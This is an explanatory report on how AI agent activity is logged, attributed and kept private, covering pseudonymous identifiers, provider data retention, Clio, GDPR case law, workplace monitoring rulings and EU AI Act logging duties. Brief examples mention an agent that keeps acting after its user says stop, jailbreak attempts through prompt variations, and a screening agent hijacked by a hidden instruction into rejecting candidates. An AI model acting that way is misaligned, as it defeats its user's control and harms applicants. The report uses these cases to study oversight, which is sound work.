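Flanagan gives the example of a traveler booking a flight. If she visits several airlines' websites herself, an observer learns that she may be planning a trip. But she might ask an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. The agent's record then contains her goals, constraints and the decisions she was willing to leave to software. Flanagan points out that nobody involved in the booking necessarily needs all of this information.

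Suppose the traveller is called Maya and her agent deals with several companies:

| Who holds the record | What it contains | What a reader could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | A request to bring an oxygen device on a flight on 14 January | She may have a lung condition |
| Recruitment site | An interview on 14 January | She is looking for a job |
| Calendar service | A day's leave marked "family visit" | Little on its own |
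| Deployer | Her full instruction and the agent's steps | All of this, and that the family visit is a cover story |

The agent's written reasoning may also contain guesses about Maya, such as a diagnosis she never mentioned. A wrong guess can harm her as much as a correct one if her employer or insurer reads it.

### How a stable identifier joins the records

If Maya's agent identifies itself as `assistant:5521` everywhere, two companies can link its visits without knowing her name. Giving each customer a separate signing key would allow the same linking. If the airline and the recruitment site compared records, they would find that the person with the oxygen device is also the one with the interview. If either company later learned her name, it could attach the name to everything the agent has done at both.

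In their paper on identifiers, Chan and colleagues compare tracking users through their agents to the way cookies track people across websites. They expect agents that stay active for a long time to reveal a lot about their users' preferences, which advertisers and political campaigns could use to influence the agents. Services might also rank users by traits that correlate with fraud, and so refuse some people unfairly.

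The identifiers that link audit records across companies create the same risk. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that a trace identifier, a list of earlier agents and the links between events reveal the rough size of a task, who took part and how they divided the work. For example, a supplier that receives a request with `merger-planner` and `legal-review` in its delegation chain could guess that its customer is about to buy another company, even if the request is only for office furniture.

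Removing the shared identifier does not always stop companies from linking a person's records. An airline and a company interviewing Maya both need her name, so they could still match their records of her. Changing identifiers therefore protects people most at services that do not need to know who they are, such as a price-comparison site or a medical encyclopedia.

### Identifiers that change between services or tasks

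A deployer can give the same agent a different pseudonymous identifier at each service and keep the means to reconnect them. One way to do this works as follows:

1. The deployer creates a secret key, K.
2. For each service, it calculates an identifier from the agent's internal name and the service's name: id = F_K(agent, service). F is a keyed hash function, which always gives the same result for the same inputs but looks random to anyone without the key.
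3. The airline sees `q81x` and the recruitment site sees `m40d`. Each can recognise the agent when it returns, but they cannot match the two identifiers.
4. If the airline reports a problem with `q81x`, someone with the authority to approve the request checks it. The deployer then finds the agent whose name produces that identifier and looks up the account.

Adding a task number to the calculation gives the agent a new identifier for every task. The deployer could also use one identifier across all services within a task, like a shared trace identifier.

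| Identifier | What one service can link | What two services can link | Who can reconnect the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | All visits | All visits | Anyone with both logs |
| One per service | All visits to that service | Nothing from the identifier | The key holder |
| One per task, shared by all services | Steps in the same task | Steps in the same task | The key holder |
| One per task and service | Steps in the same task at that service | Nothing from the identifier | The key holder |

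Each gain in privacy makes it harder for someone to attribute an agent's actions. If an agent spams several forums under a different identifier at each, the deployer can still tell that the complaints concern one agent, but the forums cannot warn each other about it. If the agent gets a new identifier for every task, a forum can block it only until its next task. The forum might then limit all of the deployer's agents, including Maya's.

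If the deployer loses the key, nobody can reconnect the records, and a thief who obtains it can link identifiers that were supposed to stay separate. Chan and colleagues raise a similar concern about a deployer's table of identifiers and user accounts, which attackers could steal or an overreaching government could demand. The deployer could split the key with an independent body so that neither can use it alone, but an urgent investigation would then have to wait for both.

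Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest two variations for audit records. A company can encrypt the chain identifier so only a particular auditor can read it. It can also replace the whole delegation chain with one opaque identifier when a request leaves the company, and keep the key to that identifier in its own records. The database host would then see `x9f2` instead of Alice, her planner and her data cleaner. It could still complain about `x9f2`, but it would depend on the company to explain who was behind it.

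### Showing a service only what it needs

Changing an identifier does little for Maya's privacy if the agent attaches her whole instruction to every request. Selective disclosure lets an agent prove some facts about itself without revealing others. The airline may need to know that the agent can spend up to $400 on one ticket, but not why Maya is travelling.

In a common design, the deployer combines each fact with a different random value, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes. The agent gives the airline this signed list, along with the spending limit and its random value. The airline hashes the limit and its random value together and checks that the result is on the list, but it cannot read the other facts. Common diagnoses are few enough that, without the random values, the airline could hash each one and look for a match.

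The signature itself can become a tracking identifier if the agent shows the same signed list to two services. The deployer can prevent this by issuing a separate list for each service or by using a more complex scheme that proves a signature exists without revealing it.

Chan and colleagues suggest that if an agent's identifier includes a verified user identity, perhaps only government authorities should be able to see it. They also consider an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives, which may contain both private details and an attempt to disable the model's safeguards. A deployer could check the prompt and tell a service only whether it contains such an attempt. But the deployer cannot control what recipients do with the facts it reveals, including whether they share them.

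Attribution becomes harder because the airline's log contains only what the agent disclosed. If Maya had forbidden non-refundable tickets and the agent bought one, the airline could show that the purchase was under $400 but not that it broke her instructions. Someone would have to get the hidden facts from the deployer, which may be the party at fault.

A company can publish only the hash of a conversation in a transparency log, as Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend for sensitive content. If the company later deletes the conversation, the hash still proves that a record existed, but an investigator cannot use it to recover what the conversation said. The log's receipt also reveals that an interaction took place around the time the hash was logged, even though the content remains secret.

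### Two dials: detail and quantity

These methods limit what a record contains or what leaves the company. A company also has to decide who may read the detailed records it keeps. Chan and colleagues separate this into two choices, which work like independent dials. The first is how much detail a reader gets:

- **Aggregated:** summary statistics without individual records.
- **De-identified:** individual records without the details that identify users.
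- **Identifiable:** records linked to users.

The second is how many records the reader can reach:

- **Full access:** all of them.
- **Access by query:** those that match an approved search or filter.
- **Access on request:** particular records, for which the reader must give a compelling reason.

A manager who wants to know how often data cleaners fail needs statistics on all sessions, but little detail about each one. An investigator looking into the lost orders table needs the complete records of a few sessions. Chan and colleagues think each reader should get only the information their purpose requires, and that a third party could approve requests to identify a user. But a regulator may sometimes need detailed records on many users. In their example, the US derivatives regulator collects identifying information on traders above a certain volume so that it can combine their activity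 across accounts and brokers.

The middle settings protect privacy less than they seem to. Even without her name, Maya's record describes an oxygen device and a flight on a particular day, which may be enough for a colleague to recognise her. Several queries together can also reveal what one person did. If an analyst can ask how many people in the sales team used an agent to look for jobs, and then ask the same about everyone except the sales manager, the difference between the answers shows whether she did. A company therefore has to keep track of past queries and judge each new one alongside them.

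### Monitoring without keeping the text

A live monitor that discards the text after each check leaves little for anyone to steal or misuse later, but it cannot compare a request with earlier ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Each variation may look like an odd but harmless question on its own. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the case of an agent that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop.

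Both companies have designed systems that compare interactions over time without giving their staff access to the text. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing uses storage that the customer controls, or OpenAI's storage with encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems examine related interactions there. If they find a problem, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. Customers can share more if they want to appeal.

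Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement in which customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems search a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or work on offensive cyber capabilities. The alerts go to the customer, whose own staff review them.

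This division makes sense when an outsider has stolen a customer's key, because the customer wants to catch the thief and knows what its agents normally do. It makes less sense when the customer is misusing the model, because the person who reviews the alert may work for the person who caused it. OpenAI can still act on the category and severity, but its staff cannot read the text to check whether an alert is a false alarm, and false alarms can far outnumber real ones when misuse is rare.

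A provider without logs also cannot run the canary search for outside investigators. The customer would have to search its own records, and the investigators may not know which customer to ask.

### Retention terms in late 2026

Short retention is a compromise that gives monitors and investigators some time before the text is deleted. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a standard retention period of about 30 days for ordinary business use. The two companies differ mainly in who can avoid retention and for which models.

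| Provider | Usual terms for its models through an API | Zero retention | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days | For approved customers | OpenAI can withdraw it for particular customers and models |
| Anthropic | Deletion within 30 days | By agreement | At least 30 days by default |
| Google | Google may log prompts to detect abuse | Customers must take several steps | A separate tier with mandatory retention |

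OpenAI's documentation from November lists two exceptions for customers with zero retention. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the customer's text in encrypted logs that its staff do not review unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, OpenAI may keep and read text that its classifiers flag. It must notify the customer in writing in both cases. OpenAI also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, regardless of the contract.

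How long OpenAI keeps an agent's data also depends on the interface the developer uses. The `/v1/agents` interface is not eligible for zero retention, and data it stores to run a task remains until someone deletes it. A developer who runs the agent's loop on their own server and calls the model through `/v1/responses` can qualify for zero retention. But if that agent sends data to another company's tools, OpenAI's terms do not apply to that company's copy.

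Anthropic normally deletes API text within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, but it can keep text longer to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. In June 2026, it made 30 days the minimum retention period for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even for customers with zero-retention contracts. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the rule to versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the retained text, but a small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records each access.

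Anthropic has since relaxed the rule for some customers. Eligible organisations can use the Fable models with zero retention in their own internal applications until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards becomes available to them. In late November, Anthropic said it was still introducing that system in phases. This temporary option does not cover the Mythos models, which are available only to approved partners.

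Buying access through another company's cloud does not avoid the default. AWS offers some models, including Fable 5, only to customers who choose a setting that lets AWS retain data and share it with the model's provider. Google Cloud requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share their prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

For Google's own models, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* says that customers have to take specific actions in several areas to get zero retention. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that reviewed the terms, describes a stricter tier with mandatory retention for models Google designates as "Advanced AI".

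The deployer may keep its own detailed traces for years, even if the model provider applies zero retention. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a default of six years for transcripts of sessions on users' machines in apps such as Claude Code, unless the organisation has set its own limit or uses zero retention. A personal question that an employee asks a coding agent may therefore stay on record after they have left the job.

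Keeping records for 30 days would not have been long enough in the Medicare case. If an outside customer had run that agent through a provider that deleted everything after 30 days, the provider would have deleted its copy more than seven weeks before OpenAI emailed the Australian government. A company could keep records longer only for sessions that involve payments or deletions, but it would then miss unexpected harm from ordinary sessions.

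### Clio and learning from conversations in aggregate

Some questions do not require anyone to read individual records. A provider may want to know which tasks people give its agents, or whether a new kind of misuse is spreading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) presented an early system for this at Anthropic in *Clio*. It works in several steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and extracts attributes such as its topic and language. It also writes a short summary, with instructions to leave out private details.
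2. A program turns the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details. Clio discards groups that are too small.
4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that could still identify someone.
5. Clio arranges the remaining groups in a hierarchy, so analysts can move from a broad subject such as programming to narrower ones.

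Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, in several languages, and it reconstructed the topics with 94% accuracy. They also found that the amount of private information remaining fell sharply over Clio's successive steps. Real conversations can be messier than artificial ones, and the privacy checks depend on models detecting details that might identify a person. An attacker could also add many conversations similar to a target's, so that a group reaches the minimum size even though it contains only one real person.

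Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. Their conversations looked harmless individually but formed a visible pattern together. Anthropic could not tell from the group's description which accounts had produced the conversations, and it needed that information to remove them.

Anthropic later used Clio for its Economic Index, which in early 2025 matched millions of conversations to the tasks that make up different occupations. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) extended this kind of analysis to agents. For API customers, the company examined individual tool calls without trying to reconstruct their agents. This gave a broad picture of what agents do but could not show how separate calls combined into a longer task.

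*Urania* (2025), by Google researchers, proposes stronger protection through differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the published result hardly depends on any one record. Chan and colleagues had suggested the same technique for statistics about agents. For a count in which each session adds at most one, a common method draws the noise from a distribution with scale 1/ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 0.5, the count is off by two on average. This barely affects a count of 4,000 sessions, but a published count of one could easily come from zero sessions or three.

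Aggregates cannot identify the agent behind a single incident, because the noise, the minimum group size and the removal of unusual details all hide what any one session contributed. Suppose the company with the ten data cleaners had kept only summaries. It might have learned that its agents often delete old tables without checking for a copy, and changed their instructions. But it could not have found out that `archiver:07` deleted the orders table, or that the task came from Alice.

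## Data-protection and workplace law as limits on detail

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person, even if it doesn't name them. A company could log an agent's every step outside the regulation if the log contained nothing about a person, but few agent logs are like that. If `cleaner:04` runs every night on a schedule and its log lists only table names and row counts, the entries describe only software. If the log also shows that the cleaner was working for Alice, it contains personal data about her. If it stores the rows the cleaner read, it contains personal data about the shop's customers too.

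### When a pseudonymous identifier is personal data

The legal position is less obvious when the company replaces Alice's name with a code such as `x9f2`. The leading case, EDPS v SRB, began with the collapse of a Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks in the EU, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on its compensation plans. It passed some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The SRB replied that it did not have to, because Deloitte could not tell who had written what.

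The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), issued on 4 September 2025, explains that pseudonymised data can be personal data for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but according to Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025), the findings apply equally to the GDPR because the two laws' definitions are essentially identical.

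The company holds the key to `x9f2`, so for the company the entry is personal data about Alice. Whether it is also personal data for the database host depends on the means the host could reasonably be expected to use to identify her. FLIB's *When do anonymized and pseudonymized data qualify as personal data?* lists the cost, the time and the available technology among the factors. A method does not count if it is illegal or would take disproportionate effort. But the host might be able to compare the code with other information it has, such as a support email that Alice sent about the same deletion. The court treats a person as identifiable when such a comparison is realistically possible, according to passages of the judgment reproduced by the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch. Maya's airline can identify her without a comparison because her name is on the ticket.

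Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) notes that the same data may be personal for an organisation and its processors (the firms that handle data on its instructions) but not for an independent recipient. Whether a log counts as personal data for a host may therefore depend on whether the host stores the log only on the company's behalf or keeps its own.

Better tracing can turn an identifier into personal data. In Breyer (2016), the Court of Justice held that a visitor's dynamic IP address could be personal data for a website's operator, because the operator had legal means to identify the visitor through the internet provider's records, for example after a cyberattack. The same reasoning probably applies to agent identifiers. If a website can complain about `q81x` and obtain the customer's name from the deployer, the identifier is more likely to be personal data for the website. If the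 deployer suspends the agent but never names the customer, the website has a better argument that the identifier is not personal data.

The court also held that the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected their comments. A company that sends Alice's coded records to an independent auditor would therefore have to tell her, even if the auditor could never identify her. Under the same ruling, a personal opinion relates to its author, and no analysis of its content or effect is needed to show this. Many prompts in agent logs contain opinions, so the same reasoning probably covers them.

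### Proposed changes to the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding its reading of the ruling to the GDPR as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person, even if a later recipient could. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reports that a draft circulated among member states in February 2026 removed this addition.

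The member states agreed their position on 21 October, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lewis Silkin reports that the position keeps the current definition of personal data and adds an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data is personal. According to a Council note on an earlier version, the article would move existing explanatory text about "means reasonably likely to be used" into the binding part of the law. It would also have the board of EU data-protection regulators give an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents outsiders from identifying people.

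Critics expect a larger effect. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports the privacy group noyb's objection that user IDs and similar codes would regularly fall outside the GDPR, and that companies would largely decide for themselves whether their data is personal. The objection is stronger for recipients such as the database host than for the company, which can identify Alice whatever the article's wording. The same Council text would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in processing personal data in the context of AI, and a company might argue that this covers its agent logs. None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament had not adopted a position when The Paypers reported, and both institutions must agree on the final wording.

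### The GDPR's principles applied to agent logs

Purpose limitation means that a company has to decide why it collects personal data and may not later use the data for something incompatible. Suppose it logs coding agents to investigate security incidents. If a manager then uses the log to rank developers by how quickly they answer their agents' questions, the same data is being used for a different purpose. "Improving our systems" is too vague a purpose to prevent this, but "finding out which agent changed or deleted production data" is specific enough for someone to check whether each field in the log serves it.

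Minimisation requires data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose, and it applies to each field separately. An investigator needs the name of the table an agent deleted but rarely needs a copy of its contents. Oswal and Cadeddu's practice of storing the names of unreviewed parameters without their values is a reasonable example of this.

The GDPR's requirements that personal data be adequate and accurate can also favour more detail. When the sales manager's agent changes a customer record and the log names only her, the company holds a misleading record about an employee, which an agent identifier would correct. Data protection can therefore justify recording more about the agent and less about the person.

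Storage limitation prohibits a company from keeping data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. A single retention period for the whole log is hard to justify because prompt text and records of deletions serve different purposes. The company could delete prompt text after two weeks and keep records of deletions for months, although a single period is easier to administer.

The company also needs a legal basis for the log. Consent seldom works between an employer and its staff, since few employees feel free to refuse. Employers therefore often rely on legitimate interest. They must identify a genuine interest, such as protecting their databases, show that the log is necessary for it, and weigh the interest against the effect on employees. A log can fail the necessity test if a less intrusive one would work equally well.

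A company has to carry out an impact assessment before it starts any monitoring that is likely to create a high risk for people. Guidelines from EU regulators list nine warning signs, two of which are usually enough to require an assessment. Continuous logging of employees has at least two, because it is systematic monitoring and employees are in a weak position to object. In the assessment, the company describes the log, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks and safeguards. If a high risk remains, the company has to consult its regulator before monitoring starts.

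### One coding agent, logged three ways

Suppose Lena, a developer in the company's Munich office, has four sessions with a coding agent in one day. She types 6,000 characters, and the agent makes 300 tool calls, 40 of which wait for her approval. In the third session a sub-agent deletes a test database, and nobody notices for a week. The company could have logged the day in three ways:

| Log | Records | What it shows about the deletion | What it shows about Lena |
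|---|---|---|---|
| Per keystroke | 6,000 | Nothing directly, because the agent ran the command | Her typing speed, her pauses and text she deleted before sending |
| Per tool call | 300 | The command, the time, the instance and whether she approved it | Her projects and the times of 40 approvals |
| Per session | 4 | At most, that the third session used the database | When she used the agent and on which project |

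The keystroke log is the most detailed log but the least useful, because the company wants to know what the agent did and the deletion command didn't come from Lena's keyboard. If she started to write that she had a migraine and then removed the sentence, the log would still contain information about her health, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other personal data. The company would struggle to show that this log is necessary when another log better shows what the agent did.

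The session log is the least intrusive. It would be enough to divide the bill between teams, but an investigator couldn't use it to tell which of the roughly 75 calls in the third session made the deletion, because it would contain no record of any of them.

The remaining log, which records each tool call, still reveals more about Lena than the company needs. If one approval comes at 14:04 and the next at 15:10, a manager could conclude that she was idle for an hour, although she may have been in a meeting or reading the agent's code. The company could number the calls so that an investigator can see their order, and give exact times only to the security team. Managers could receive a weekly total for each team.

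To find out why the sub-agent deleted the database, the company would also need the prompts. Keeping them for two weeks under restricted access would have been enough here. The right period depends on how quickly the company normally notices mistakes, so it should check its past incidents before choosing one.

### The Amazon France Logistique ruling

French authorities have ruled on very fine measurements of work, though the workers were in warehouses and used no agents. Amazon France Logistique gives its warehouse staff handheld scanners, which record tasks as they carry them out. On 27 December 2023, the French data-protection regulator fined the company €32 million for what CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) calls an excessively intrusive system. The regulator objected to three indicators:

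| Indicator | What triggered it |
|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" | Less than 1.25 seconds between two scans while storing items |
| Idle time | More than ten minutes without a scan |
| Latency time | Scanner inactivity just before or after a break |

The regulator also objected that Amazon kept the data for 31 days. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains that the regulator thought real-time data for the working day was enough. Amazon responded by switching off the first indicator and raising the idle threshold from ten to 30 minutes.

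Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, found all three indicators lawful, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*. The first indicator was meant to catch storage errors, applied to only one of four kinds of task and did not force anyone to work at a certain speed. The idle indicator ignored short pauses, and the latency indicator covered only a limited period around breaks.

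The court did uphold the objection to retention. According to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin on national rulings, Amazon was at fault for keeping the indicators without distinction for 31 days and for various purposes. It had not shown why it needed each one for that long. The court reduced the fine to €15 million, which also covered violations Amazon had not contested, such as weak security for its video surveillance.

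Precise monitoring can therefore be lawful. The court accepted a more detailed measurement of a person than most agent logs would provide, because it had a narrow purpose and a threshold. By analogy, an alert triggered when Lena's agent deletes 50 files within a minute seems easy to defend. The ruling gives little support to a dashboard that displays every pause between her approvals, because the dashboard has no threshold or comparable purpose.

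The court also did not set a maximum of 31 days or any other number. A company could win or lose with a shorter or longer period, depending on whether it can explain that period. The ruling is French, and the Conseil d'État declined to refer any questions to the Court of Justice, so a regulator in another EU country could take a stricter view of the indicators.

### Workplace rules in Germany, the UK and the US

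In Germany, Lena's employer may need permission for the log from its works council, the body that employees elect to represent them. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a say over technical equipment intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German labour courts have long held that the employer's intention does not matter if the equipment is capable of such monitoring. A tool-call log with Lena's name in it meets that test, even if the company only wants to find faulty agents. If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Works councils can bargain over the choices in the table above, along with who may read the log and whether managers may use it in a performance review.

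The legal limits depend largely on whether the employer can see the records. In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts in a browser, where the employer had no access to what OpenAI recorded. A court would probably rule differently on a coding agent that runs under the company's account and sends logs to the company's server.

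Courts as well as works councils can limit monitoring. In 2017, Germany's Federal Labour Court considered the dismissal of a web developer whose employer had installed software that recorded every keystroke and took regular screenshots. The court refused to use the recordings as evidence because the employer had no specific suspicion of a crime or serious misconduct when it began recording. A company that logs keystrokes just in case they become useful may be unable to use them in court.

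The UK kept the GDPR's main principles after leaving the EU. Its data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. The ICO lists keystroke monitoring among the practices that need an impact assessment. It tells employers to use the least intrusive method that achieves their purpose and to inform workers of the monitoring, except in rare cases when it is covert. It also warns that people expect more privacy when working at home, where many coding agents run. British law has no general equivalent of the German works council's veto.

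US law is mostly about notice. The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts the interception of messages but has exceptions for consent and some business uses, so employers usually announce monitoring in a policy that staff accept. New York requires written notice of electronic monitoring when an employee is hired, and Connecticut and Delaware have similar rules. An employer could comply with all of these laws and still log every keystroke. California's privacy law, which has fully covered employees since 2023, goes further by limiting collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. Since January 2026, California's rules have also required a business to complete a risk assessment before it uses automated processing to infer a worker's performance from systematic observation. Federal labour law restricts employer spying on union organising, so searching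 agent prompts for the word "union" could be illegal anywhere in the country.

### When a court overrides a deletion policy

A court can order a company to keep data that its own retention policy would delete. OpenAI normally removed deleted ChatGPT chats within 30 days. On 13 May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered it to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms* (Rubenfeld and Whitford, 2025) reports that the order included chats that users had marked for deletion. It also covered calls through OpenAI's API, the interface that many agents use, unless the customer had a zero-retention agreement. The court ended the duty to preserve new data that autumn, but OpenAI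 had to keep what it had already saved.

The publishers then wanted to read some of the logs. They first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) gives the period as December 2022 to November 2024 and adds that the sample left out business and API customers. (News reports sometimes merge the two disputes. Gülen (2025), in *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats*, describes the sample as what the May order made OpenAI keep, but that order was much broader.)

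OpenAI later objected to handing over the whole sample. It argued that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 that did. It proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this and gave OpenAI seven days to deliver the logs with identifying details removed. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he also rejected the argument that production would invade users' privacy.

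Removing names may not have protected everyone in the sample, just as it would not fully protect Maya, but the court evidently thought OpenAI's safeguards reduced this risk enough. For a company that runs agents, deletion protects only data that is already gone when a dispute begins, because US courts expect parties to stop deleting relevant records once they can reasonably foresee a lawsuit.

Separate identifiers can also reduce how many records the company has to keep. If it expects to sue the database host over the orders table, it has to preserve the records of that deletion. If the log separates agents, it could keep the sessions of `archiver:07` and the agents above it and let the rest expire. If the agents share one account, it might have to keep the records of all ten data cleaners and of everyone who used them.

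An order from a US court can also conflict with the GDPR, a problem OpenAI raised in its case. The regulation lets a company keep data it needs for legal claims, but a foreign court order does not automatically justify transferring personal data abroad. A company with staff in Munich and a lawsuit in New York has to decide what data to keep and transfer so that it complies with both the court order and the GDPR.

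### Security as a reason for detailed records

Security teams often have good grounds for keeping detailed logs. The GDPR requires appropriate security, and its introductory text recognises network security as a legitimate interest where the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Some laws require logs outright, including the EU's AI Act for certain systems. Investigators may also need details that nobody expected to matter.

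Detailed records can also protect the people whose data an agent handles. Companies have 72 hours to report many personal data breaches to their regulator, and the Council's omnibus position would extend this to 96. If an agent leaks customer details and the log shows which 12 rows it read, the company can warn those 12 people. It may have to warn every customer, or guess who was affected, if the log shows only that a shared account opened the table.

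Regulators accept this reasoning, but with conditions. The CNIL, the French regulator that fined Amazon, issued a recommendation on security logs in 2021. It wants companies to record who created, read, changed or deleted personal data and when, and it generally considers six months to a year a suitable period for keeping these records. That is far longer than the 31 days it condemned in the warehouses, because the logs serve a different purpose. The CNIL expects companies to avoid copying the data itself into the log, to protect the log against tampering and to analyse it actively for signs of misuse, since a log that nobody examines does little for security. Its guidance also cites using such logs to count employees' working hours as an example of improper use.

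The company could therefore keep the record of the sub-agent's deletion for a year without giving Lena's manager access. If the security team later suspects Lena of misconduct, the company would need a rule, agreed in advance with the works council, on who may search her sessions and what evidence they need first. Records that leave the company should also be limited because, as Flanagan warns, the information that services exchange to establish trust in an agent could identify its user.

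## Laws that require records, and who answers for what they show

Data-protection law limits what a company may record about people, but other laws require it to keep records. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs from AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. An agent that screens job applications would therefore be covered, though one that tidies up a database usually would not.

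### The AI Act's logging duties

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definitions of "provider" and "deployer". A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. The provider is usually the developer of the agent software, who may not be the company that hosts the model. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. A company that builds an agent to screen its own job applicants is both a provider and a deployer.

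| Article | Who has the duty | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, when designing the system | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer | Monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the logs to capture events that help people recognise when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially. The logs must also help the provider monitor the system after it goes on sale and help the deployer monitor its daily operation.

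None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed above, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

Six months is a minimum. The period has to suit the system's purpose, so a company may need to keep some logs longer, while data-protection law may require it to delete others sooner. The duty covers only logs under the company's control. If the screening agent calls an outside model provider that deletes its records after 30 days, the company needs its own log of what the agent did to have a record for the full six months.

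A log kept for six months would still have existed when OpenAI sent its email, 83 days after the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal. But the Act would probably not have required one even if the portal had been in Europe. The agent was doing general research, which is not a high-risk use, and the Act largely exempts testing before a system goes on the market.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to store the logs and to put competent people with real authority in charge of oversight. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the regulator. An employer must also tell workers' representatives and the affected staff before using such a system at work. Breaches of these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

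### Whether the Act requires a record for each agent

Suppose the company screens applications with ten copies of one program, `screener:01` to `screener:10`, and each copy starts sub-agents to check references. Article 12 applies to a "system". The definition of an AI system does not mention copies, sessions or sub-agents, and the ten screeners share a design and a purpose, so the company could probably treat them all as one system. A single log that did not distinguish between the screeners might then satisfy the article's wording.

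The Act names a smaller unit in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. "Each use" is close to a session. Since legislators named this unit for only one kind of system, it is hard to argue that Article 12 requires session records for every system.

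The purposes of the log are a better argument for recording more detail. Suppose `screener:04` reads an application with a hidden instruction and starts to reject good candidates. A combined log would show more rejections than usual, but the company could not tell which copy had gone wrong. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough when people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This is persuasive about what investigators need, but as a reading of the law it goes further than the text of Article 12, which does not mention delegation.

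aai-institute's *record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, and that a company should work this out from its risk assessment and the system's purpose. If the assessment identifies hidden instructions as a risk, the company has a good reason to record the instance. The Act therefore requires logs per system, and may indirectly require them per agent where copies can behave differently, but no standard or court has settled this.

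### Trading algorithms and hospital users

Some older rules do specify the unit that records must identify. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, and its companion regulation require investment firms to report each trade to a regulator by the end of the next working day. If an algorithm made the investment decision or executed the trade, the report must identify the algorithm. A 2017 technical standard requires a unique identifier for each set of code or trading strategy, which the firm must use consistently and never give to another algorithm. If a person and an algorithm, or several of either, took part in executing a trade, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance.

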